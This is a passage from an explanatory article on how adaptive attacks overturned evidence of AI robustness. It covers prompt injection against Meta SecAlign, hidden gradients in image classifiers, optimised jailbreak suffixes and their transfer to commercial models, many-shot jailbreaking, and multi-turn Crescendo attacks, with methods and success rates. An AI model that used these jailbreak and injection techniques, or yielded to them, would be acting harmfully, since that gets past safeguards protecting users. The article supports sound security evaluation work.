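# New attack methods that overturned accepted evidence of AI robustness

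## What a robustness test shows and how a new kind of attack undoes it

Robustness testing means deliberately attacking an AI model's safeguards to find out whether they hold. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying an attacker. Developers cite the results of these tests when they call a safeguard robust, but the results can be badly misleading. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, described a safeguard that let through about 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed collection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, searched for attacks tuned to the same safeguard and got through in 96% of their test cases. The gap comes partly from how the two groups attacked and partly from how they counted successes.

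### Models, safeguards and attackers

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This is enough for it to answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Learning to predict text doesn't prevent a model from helping with a crime, so developers add safeguards afterwards. Refusal training is further training on examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as harmful.

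These safeguards face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by planting instructions in material the model reads. Many models now work as agents, which read emails and web pages and take actions on a user's behalf. An agent that opens a web page containing planted instructions might send off private files without its user asking. Chen and colleagues note that OWASP, a software security organisation, has ranked prompt injection as the top threat to agents since 2023.

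Meta SecAlign defends only against prompt injection. Its developers trained an existing model on inputs with an instruction planted in the data, rewarding answers to the user's request over answers to the planted instruction.

### What a test has to specify

Every test depends on a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, access and resources. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write anything into untrusted material and who knows the user's request and the format in which the model receives it. The attacker cannot change the user's message or relabel planted text as trusted. They state no limit on the number of tries.

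What an attacker can do depends heavily on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can read the model's internal values, so they can calculate which change to an input will most increase the chance that the model obeys. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box systems that return only the finished text from those that also return the model's probability for each possible word, which an attacker can use to judge how close a failed attempt came to working. Some attackers can also retrain the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) leaves this out of its account of how to measure attacks because retraining needs a separate setup.

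Attack success rate sounds self-explanatory and isn't. It can mean the share of attempts that work, or the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt works, and the two can lie far apart. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, which had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, complied with 31% of them when asked once. They put each request to the model 50 times, with its word choice set to be more random and with no jailbreak at all, and it complied at least once with 83%. (The studies used different judges, so the exact gap is soft. Some of the requests were also fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.)

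The last distinction is between static test sets and adaptive attacks. A static test set is a fixed collection of attack inputs that testers reuse unchanged across defences and models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes inputs against the particular defence under test. The attacker tries something, looks at the response, keeps whatever came closest to working and tries again.

The 2% figure for Meta SecAlign is Chen and colleagues' own result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. When Nasr and colleagues tested 80 AgentDojo cases, a single fixed template succeeded 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 35% of the time against the underlying model without the safeguard. Their adaptive search, with up to 800 queries per case, succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 100% of the time against the underlying model.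 The safeguard therefore appears to stop six out of seven otherwise successful attacks when tested with the template, but almost none when tested with the search.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring, which counts the search as successful on a case if any one of its 800 queries works. But a real attacker also needs only one query to work. Chen and colleagues themselves found a similar gap on another benchmark, AlpacaFarm, where static attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time and an adaptive white-box attack succeeded 47.1% of the time. They now concede in their paper that prompt injection remains unsolved.

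### The statistics of a clean result

Suppose a tester makes 500 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing no successes at all is (1 − *p*)^500. This shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.597%

If the true rate were any higher than that, a clean run of 500 would turn up less than one time in twenty. The general formula, with *n* in place of 500, comes from medical statistics, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer: with no events in *n* trials, the bound is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/500, or 0.6%. (The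 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20.)

The 0.6% success rate is per attempt, and an attacker can easily make many attempts. At exactly that rate, another 500 tries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues do the same calculation for a request with a 1% chance per try and get 98% over 392 tries.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester notices every success. AI tests often violate both assumptions. Suppose the 500 attempts are really ten attack templates, each filled with 50 different harmful requests, and each template works on nearly all requests or nearly none. The tester then has something closer to ten trials than 500, and the formula gives an upper bound of 26%. The tester can also miss successes, because a person or, more often, another model has to judge whether each response is harmful. If that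 judge catches only half of the real successes, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 1.2%. Judges also label some harmless responses as harmful, and their error rates differ between systems. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system.

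A tester can repair all of this with more templates and a better judge. The limit that no tester can repair by working harder on the same test is that the bound holds only for attacks from the same source as the sample. Say that attackers use known methods some of the time and a new method for a share *w* of their attempts. The overall success rate is then

(1 − *w*) × *p*(known) + *w* × *p*(new)

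Five hundred failed attempts with known methods put an upper bound of 0.6% on *p*(known), but *p*(new) could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Fifty thousand failed attempts would lower the bound on *p*(known) to 0.006% without constraining *p*(new). The attacker also chooses *w*. An attacker who learns that the new method works will use nothing else, so the overall rate becomes *p*(new).

Drug safety has a milder version of this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask, when a study reports zero harms, how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Unlike patients, attackers adapt to defeat what is being tested, so a figure such as 0.6% should always be reported with its threat model. In the terms that Chouldechova and colleagues propose, a success rate estimates a definite quantity only once the tester has specified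 what counts as success, which harmful goals are included, and under what conditions the attacker works.

### Four ways in which the evidence fails

When a new attack defeats a safeguard that had passed its tests, the evidence for that safeguard was often flawed from the start, though people tend to call it outdated. To find out which it was, researchers can run the new attack on the original system, unchanged, with only the access that attackers had at the time. If the attack succeeds, the original conclusion was already wrong when it was drawn; otherwise, it was right at the time and has since become outdated.

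The most common error discovered is a test that was too weak from the start, as with Meta SecAlign. The search that reached 96% wrote text into untrusted material, which Chen and colleagues' threat model already allowed, and it worked on the model as released. A test can be too weak because the tester skipped a method well known in the field or because nobody had invented the method yet. The difference matters a lot for blame, but the safeguard was weak either way.

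Evidence ages when attackers gain a new kind of access. A company may test a model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window, and later let customers retrain it, publish its weights, or have them stolen. The test results still hold for attacks through the chat window, but they don't cover the new access. The same attack can expose a gap in the original evidence or show that the evidence has aged, depending on when attackers gained access. Chen and colleagues published Meta SecAlign's weights along with the method, so attackers had white-box access from the first day, and a white-box attack on it exposes a gap in the original evidence. The same attack on a model whose weights leaked a year after testing would be a case of ageing.

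Evidence also ages when the model gains a feature that opens a new route for attack. The simplest example is a longer context, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Nobody can test a model that reads a few pages against an attack that needs several hundred, so extending the context can make the attack possible without anyone having made a mistake. Similarly, a safeguard that developers have tested only on text has not been shown to stop instructions hidden in a picture, and Chen and colleagues report that an adaptive attack through images has succeeded against a version of Meta SecAlign. But because a new feature changes the system, a developer who keeps citing the old result for the new version is overstating the evidence.

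The other error a new attack can expose is overstatement, where the claim was broader than the test. The test results themselves may be sound. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by stating that their safeguard does not address jailbreaks, and that they have not tested attacks that spread several mutually supporting injections across different messages. Summarizing their findings as "the model is secure" leaves out those limits. Claims based on a mathematical proof can also be too broad. DFC, a cipher entered in the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard, came with its designers' proof of security against some forms of attack. Other cryptographers then applied attacks from outside the proof's mathematical model to cut-down versions of the cipher, according to the *Status Report on the First Round of the Development* of that standard.

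### What one success refutes

How much damage a single successful attack does depends on what the developer claimed.

One successful attack disproves the universal claim that "no attack within this threat model succeeds", however many earlier attacks failed. No number of failed attacks could have proved the claim either. Nasr and colleagues note that an evaluation can at most try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. The success does need to be reproducible, because language models respond partly at random and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study whose automatic judge marked some responses as harmful when they contained only placeholder symbols, until the researchers filtered them out. A single success that nobody can repeat or inspect might be an error of that sort.

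A frequency claim has the form "fewer than 1% of attacks from this source succeed". If one of the 500 attempts in the earlier example had worked, the 95% upper bound would have risen from 0.6% to just under 1%, which would still have supported the claim. An attack from outside the source doesn't contradict the claim either, but it makes the claim less useful, because the claim now describes a kind of attack that a well-informed attacker has no reason to use.

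Some robustness claims state how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, measured in hours, queries or dollars. Such claims are an old idea in computer security. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden had students break into a system to measure the effort involved. The breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours. A student who broke in after four hours did not refute that estimate. Only a success that takes much less effort than the claim allows counts against it.

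By that standard, the evidence supports the claim that Meta SecAlign makes prompt injection harder. When the search succeeded, it needed a median of 37 queries to find its first working attack, about two and a half times the 14 it needed against the same underlying model without the safeguard. But 37 queries is still very few for an automated program, and anyone who later copies a working attack needs fewer.

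## Re-attacks on defences for image classifiers, 2016 to 2020

Image-classifier researchers found the gap between static and adaptive tests years before Meta SecAlign existed. An image classifier is a model that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Between 2016 and 2020, four re-tests, all co-authored by Nicholas Carlini, re-attacked published defences with methods chosen for each defence. Most of the defences lost most or all of the protection their designers had reported. The main exception was adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself.

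### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They could make it output any label by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value, a change nobody can see. Most of the re-tests used two smaller collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object).

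Write *x* for the image, *y* for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. The loss *L* is a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. (Some studies use the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, known as L2, and look for the smallest change that works.)

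A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, so trying out combinations is hopeless. A white-box attacker can instead compute the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each number went up a little. The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats one step:

*x*(next) = Proj[ *x*(now) + α · sign(gradient of *L* at *x*(now)) ]

Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Proj then brings any value that is more than ε from its original back within that limit. After enough steps, the predicted label usually changes.

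Researchers mostly report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them. A defence can score well on this measure without being any safer. If it makes the gradient useless to the attacker, PGD, which relies on the gradient, fails to find adversarial examples that still exist.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation did this by accident. Its designers trained one network, then trained a second of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The last step of such a network, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. During training the designers divided the scores by a constant *T*, the temperature, and they set *T* back to 1 when the network was in use. They reported that distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On handwritten digits the rate fell steadily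 as they raised the temperature, from 24% at *T* = 5 to 0.5% at *T* = 100, which looks like good evidence that distillation caused the drop.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that defensive distillation also stopped a second attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single large step. The same month, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack made a distilled network assign the label they chose to 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

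In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner explain what had gone wrong with the earlier tests. Because training divides the scores by 100, the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. They measured the average total size of the scores at 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. In use, the scores go into the softmax undivided. A wrong label that trails the right one by 10 points gets a probability of roughly e^(−10), or 0.00005. One that trails by 1,000 points gets e^(−1000), which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

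An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by *T* again. This cannot change which score is highest, so every image keeps its label. Carlini and Wagner also built three new attacks that work on the scores rather than the probabilities, and these succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation did force slightly larger changes to the images (on MNIST the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2), but they judged the benefit marginal. Dividing by *T* did not make the fast gradient sign attack work, and they say they cannot explain why.

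### Ten detectors

By 2017 some researchers had turned from labelling adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One had caught 99% of the examples produced by simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those produced by the stronger attack and flagged 28% of ordinary images as adversarial.

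Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker who knew how each of ten detectors worked could beat all of them. One design trained the classifier to put adversarial examples into an extra category, and on MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the modified classifier, so the images had to avoid the extra category too. The attack succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more change than in attacks on the unmodified classifier.

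Another detector relied on a statistical pattern that seemed to distinguish adversarial digits from real ones. The pattern came from the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly black and which typical attacks lighten slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The detector that did best ran each image through the network many times, switching off different neurons at random, and flagged the image if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with 60% of the adversarial examples still detected. Had they stopped there, the defence would have seemed to pass a respectable adaptive test. They found that gradient descent worked poorly on their loss function, replaced it with one averaged over several fixed choices of which neurons to switch off, and succeeded 98% of the time. The defence meant that CIFAR-10 images needed about five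 times as much change, though still too little to see. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken".

### How a defence can hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the problem with distillation was common. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers named obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the threat model of each original paper.

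A network computes a label through a chain of steps. The attacker gets the gradient by multiplying the slopes of all the steps, so one bad slope ruins the result. A defence can ruin the gradient with a step that jumps instead of sloping, a random step whose slope changes each time, or a chain so long that the product shrinks to almost nothing or becomes huge. None of these prevents a slightly altered image from getting the wrong label.

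If a step in the defence is discontinuous, the attacker picks a smooth function that approximates it. The attacker uses this function only to compute the gradient, and the image still goes through the real defence when the model computes a label. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but any image that succeeds does so against the real defence. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Against a randomised defence, they average the gradient over many random draws.

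Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel has no effect unless it crosses a tenth, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The designers built their own attack to handle this, and reported 50% accuracy under it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training.

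To compute the gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced the *k*th digit with max(*x* − *k*/10, 0). For a pixel of 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each number up gives back the original code, but the first six numbers rise smoothly with the pixel's value, so the attacker can tell whether to lighten or darken the pixel. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, no better than a network without the encoding. For the version with adversarial training it fell from 80% to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone, because the designers had trained that model to resist only their own weak attack.

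The original paper already contained evidence that its white-box attack was weak. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with white-box access can also use the transferred examples, so a white-box attack that does worse must be a poor one. Athalye and colleagues list this among several signs of a hidden gradient. Other signs are that one large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and that an attack with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails.

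Some designers had considered the kind of attack that later broke their defence, but dismissed it. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers wrote that an attack over a larger set of random choices would be "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% by averaging over the random choices.

### Thirteen defences that mostly had adaptive tests

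After 2018, designers of defences knew about adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences were tested adaptively in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences (twelve for images and one for speech recognition) and got past every one. "Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, since they describe three of the thirteen papers as having no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks.

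The table gives six of the CIFAR-10 results. The limit on the change is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many models, each of which answers a yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
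| Diverse ensemble | Trains several models to differ in their wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the answers over blends with other images | about 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs them | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each category | 55% | 37% |

The attacks behind these numbers required no new techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues say that the tools for testing these defences properly already existed. For the diverse ensemble, the designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the size of each step lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack from three different starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, reduced accuracy to zero. In the terms of the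 previous section, the original tests were too weak from the start, and the designers could have known this.

Other adaptive tests failed because they used the wrong objective. The designers of one detector combined four aims into a single loss, and the search could not satisfy all of them at once. Tramèr and colleagues used a simple search between the original image and a strongly misclassified one, which reduced that detector's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% without ever triggering it. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results, which reduces the concern that a small group of attackers was judging other people's work.

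All the defences in the table that kept a substantial part of their accuracy were built on some form of adversarial training. Mixup inference is the clearest example. Its base model scored 42.5% without the blending, and the blending added about one percentage point.

### What held up

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training:

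choose weights θ to minimise the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above. At each stage of training, PGD looks for the worst change it can find to each image, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the changed image correctly. The method works only if the gradient is good enough for PGD to find strong attacks, so it does not depend on hiding the gradient.

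Athalye and colleagues included this form of adversarial training among the nine defences they examined. Their attack left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and they could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. They noted that the designers had run all of the checks for hidden gradients. The claim held up partly because it was modest. An ordinary network labels about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while this one mislabelled more than half under attack. Training against changes limited by ‖δ‖∞ also gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways, and researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet.

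Adding other defences to adversarial training often made models less robust. Accuracy under attack fell to 0.16% with k-Winners Take All, 30% with thermometer encoding and 32% with ME-Net. Each addition interfered with the gradient, so during training PGD could no longer find the strong adversarial examples that the model needed to learn from.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, made this kind of testing routine. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, the FAB attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradient. The settings are fixed, so designers cannot weaken the test by choosing too few steps. An image counts as correctly labelled only if none of the four attacks makes the classifier mislabel it. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed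 badly, but at least one always worked well.

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed the best known accuracy for each one next to the AutoAttack figure. The best known accuracy matters because AutoAttack is not fully adaptive, since it runs a new search on each model but is not redesigned for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own attacks on four defences and found that it only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to detectors.

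Adversarial training is one of the few defences that still have any advantage against adaptive attacks, according to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), which also calls its performance poor. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used robustness benchmark in July 2026. *VanillaBench* also finds that the newest robust models have closed part of the accuracy gap with ordinary models on unaltered images. The gap remains substantial, particularly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories rather than the ten in CIFAR-10.

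### Whether designers followed the advice

Carlini and Wagner had already offered basic advice in 2017, which was to use the strongest known attacks, show that the defence withstands an attacker who knows how it works, test on more than MNIST, and release the code. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned such advice into a checklist. The checklist includes stating a precise threat model, trying several kinds of attack, and confirming that adaptive attacks do better than generic ones. They warned that the items were "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could satisfy all of them and the effective defence by Madry and colleagues did not.

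The advice to release code seems to have worked. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code, while the designers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study published their code or supplied it on request. This saved a lot of effort, because rebuilding the defences for the 2018 re-test had taken five times as long as attacking them.

The record on adaptive testing is weaker. Five of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study came out that year, well after the checklist, yet two of those five papers had no explicit adaptive analysis and a third concentrated on attackers who did not know about the defence. A paper could also follow the checklist without giving substantive answers. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), in a version revised after the checklist appeared, answers it item by item. Where the checklist calls for a precise threat model, the paper mostly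 lists components that the defence does not have, and does not state what the attacker knows or how much they may change the input.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the designers of asymmetrical adversarial training "seemed to have done everything right", and they initially expected the defence to resist their attacks. But the attack the designers had used to test it could improve its measure of success by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. An attack without this flaw reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

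## Experiments that introduced new attacks through the prompt

The image-classifier defences mostly fell to existing methods. With language models, researchers first had to find out which attacks were possible. Early tests mostly used short prompts written by people and gave the attacker one or a few tries. Each attack in this section removes one of those limits: a program writes the prompt, the prompt becomes very long, the attacker responds to refusals, or the attacker tries thousands of times.

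### Optimised suffixes

In early 2023 people wrote jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the work had mostly failed. Gradient attacks work on images because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. A language model reads tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word, and an attacker can only swap one token for another. A group that included Nicholas Carlini reported that automatic search did not reliably produce attacks on text. This could mean that refusal training resists automated attacks, but it could equally mean that the search was weak.

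The search turned out to be weak. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a string of 20 tokens, the suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Their program looked for the suffix that minimises

loss = −log *p*(an agreeing opening | request + suffix)

where *p* is the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help. Once a model has started that way, it usually carries on. The loss covers only the opening, so the attacker doesn't need to know what a harmful answer would contain, and one suffix can work on many requests.

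Because the gradient gives only a rough estimate of what a token swap will do, the program used it to shortlist swaps, then ran the model on 512 of them and kept the best one. It did this 500 times, for a total of 256,000 evaluations.

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. They optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 new ones. Against the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix worked on 84% of the new requests. AutoPrompt, an older search program, succeeded on 35% with the same number of evaluations, and two other older methods succeeded on 1% or less. Against Vicuna-7B, another open model, AutoPrompt and Zou and colleagues' program both reached 98%. AutoPrompt could therefore break Vicuna once it had the right objective, and the better search mattered mainly for Llama 2.

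All of this required white-box access, which outsiders don't have to commercial models. More surprisingly, the attack transferred to commercial models when Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and sent them, unchanged, with 388 test requests.

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
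| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(The paper's text gives slightly higher totals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than its table does. The PaLM 2 figures are generous to the attacker, because a suffix counted as successful if any of eight answers complied.)

Transfer lets a black-box attacker search for a suffix without using the developer's interface, contrary to a common assumption. All 256,000 evaluations ran on the attacker's computers, and the commercial model received only a few queries per request, so a company monitoring for suspicious volumes of traffic would not have noticed the attack. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes may have transferred best to the GPT models because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT. They also found that a long search could overfit, with the suffix improving on the open models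 while getting worse on the commercial ones.

They sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. One early reply from researchers was the perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over the tokens)

Ordinary sentences score low and the random-looking strings that the search produces score very high, so a filter can block those strings with little compute. But the filter detects gibberish rather than harmful content, so it doesn't stop a jailbreak written in normal prose. An attacker who knows about the filter can also add a readability term to the loss. As with the detectors of 2017, a fair test would run the search against the filter and the model together.

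The transfer rates in the table don't describe current models. All five commercial models are years out of date, and Claude 2 already resisted nearly all of these suffixes in 2023. Automated search in general has lasted much better, as the 2025 attack on Meta SecAlign showed.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

The second limit to be relaxed was prompt length. At the start of 2023, a typical model could read about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). A little over a year later, some models could read a million or more. Developers extended the context window because users wanted to give models whole books and codebases, but this also let attackers use longer prompts.

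Language models learn from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Several groups had already tried to exploit this with a few invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) used up to 256 such exchanges, followed by the question the attacker wanted answered.

Most of their experiments used Claude 2.0. They measured the share of harmful responses with an automatic judge that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. On requests involving violence, deception, discrimination or regulated goods, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising at their longest prompts, which were about 70,000 tokens. A tester in early 2023 could not have run this experiment on most models. If the longest prompts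 were the ones with 256 examples, each example took around 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have held only about 15.

That excuse doesn't cover everything. Anil and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, where an example takes up very little space. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models they tested give the bad answer, including Llama 2 70B, which could read only 4,096 tokens. (A model that agrees with a nasty statement is, of course, much less dangerous than one that explains how to build a weapon.)

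The success of the attack follows a power law:

−(average of log *P*) = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples and *P* is the probability that the model produces a particular harmful answer. *C* sets the model's initial resistance, and α sets how fast that resistance falls as the attacker adds examples. If *K* is above zero, some resistance remains however many examples the attacker uses.

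This example uses the illustrative values *C* = 12, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, and treats every request as equally hard.

- With 4 examples, 12/√4 = 6, so *P* = e^(−6), or about 0.25%.
- With 16 examples, 12/√16 = 3, so *P* is about 5%.
- With 64 examples, 12/√64 = 1.5, so *P* is about 22%.
- With 256 examples, 12/√256 = 0.75, so *P* is about 47%.

A tester who tried this model 100 times with four examples would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. But a tester who can read the model's probabilities can easily measure the fall in negative log probability from 6 to 3, even though the attack still nearly always fails, and can extend the line to estimate how often longer prompts would succeed. Anil and colleagues recommend measuring log probabilities for this reason.

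The same formula explains why more refusal training didn't solve the problem. Anil and colleagues found that training raised *C* but left α roughly unchanged. In the example, suppose that training doubles *C* to 24. With 256 examples, *P* drops from 47% to 22%, but the attacker can get back to 47% with 1,024 examples, since 24/√1,024 is again 0.75. The attacker therefore needs four times as many examples when *C* doubles, while the longest context windows had grown by a factor of 250.

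Training aimed at this attack had the same weakness. Anil and colleagues trained a model to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested it on longer ones. *C* rose again and α hardly changed. They concede that this training might be enough for a model with a short context window, which may not fit enough examples for the attack to work. They also found that the attack needed fewer examples on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, probably because larger models are better at in-context learning. If so, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without also making the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

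Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing the paper, and it put mitigations in place on its own systems. The paper reports tests of two changes to the prompt, both on deception requests with 205 examples. Adding demonstrations of refusals reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, and adding a warning before and after the user's prompt reduced it to 2%.

The 2% figure is impressive, but like Meta SecAlign's, it comes from attacks that nobody had tuned to the defence. Anil and colleagues also had not yet determined how much the warning reduces usefulness.

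Those were 2024 results on models that are now old, and later work supports them only in part. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model. But *PANDAS* (2025) tested five open models released after the original paper and found that more examples did not always help the attacker. It suggests that developers may have trained some of these models on many-shot prompts of a particular length, which would weaken the attack only at that length. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues found that a 100-example prompt worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

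The explanation is also less settled than it was. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than what the examples contained. Even repeated examples or meaningless filler could get past a model's safeguards. In-context learning can't fully explain this, because meaningless filler gives the model nothing to learn. Refusal training may work less reliably in very long prompts, perhaps because developers do most of it on short ones. If so, a filter that looks for suspicious dialogues would miss some attacks, since the attacker can leave the dialogues out.

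### Attacks over several turns

An attacker can also hold a real conversation with the model instead of putting an invented one in a long prompt. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft described Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful request in small steps. A test that sends one message and grades one reply cannot detect this, because each message may look acceptable on its own. The natural first defence is a filter that checks the whole conversation instead of only the latest message.

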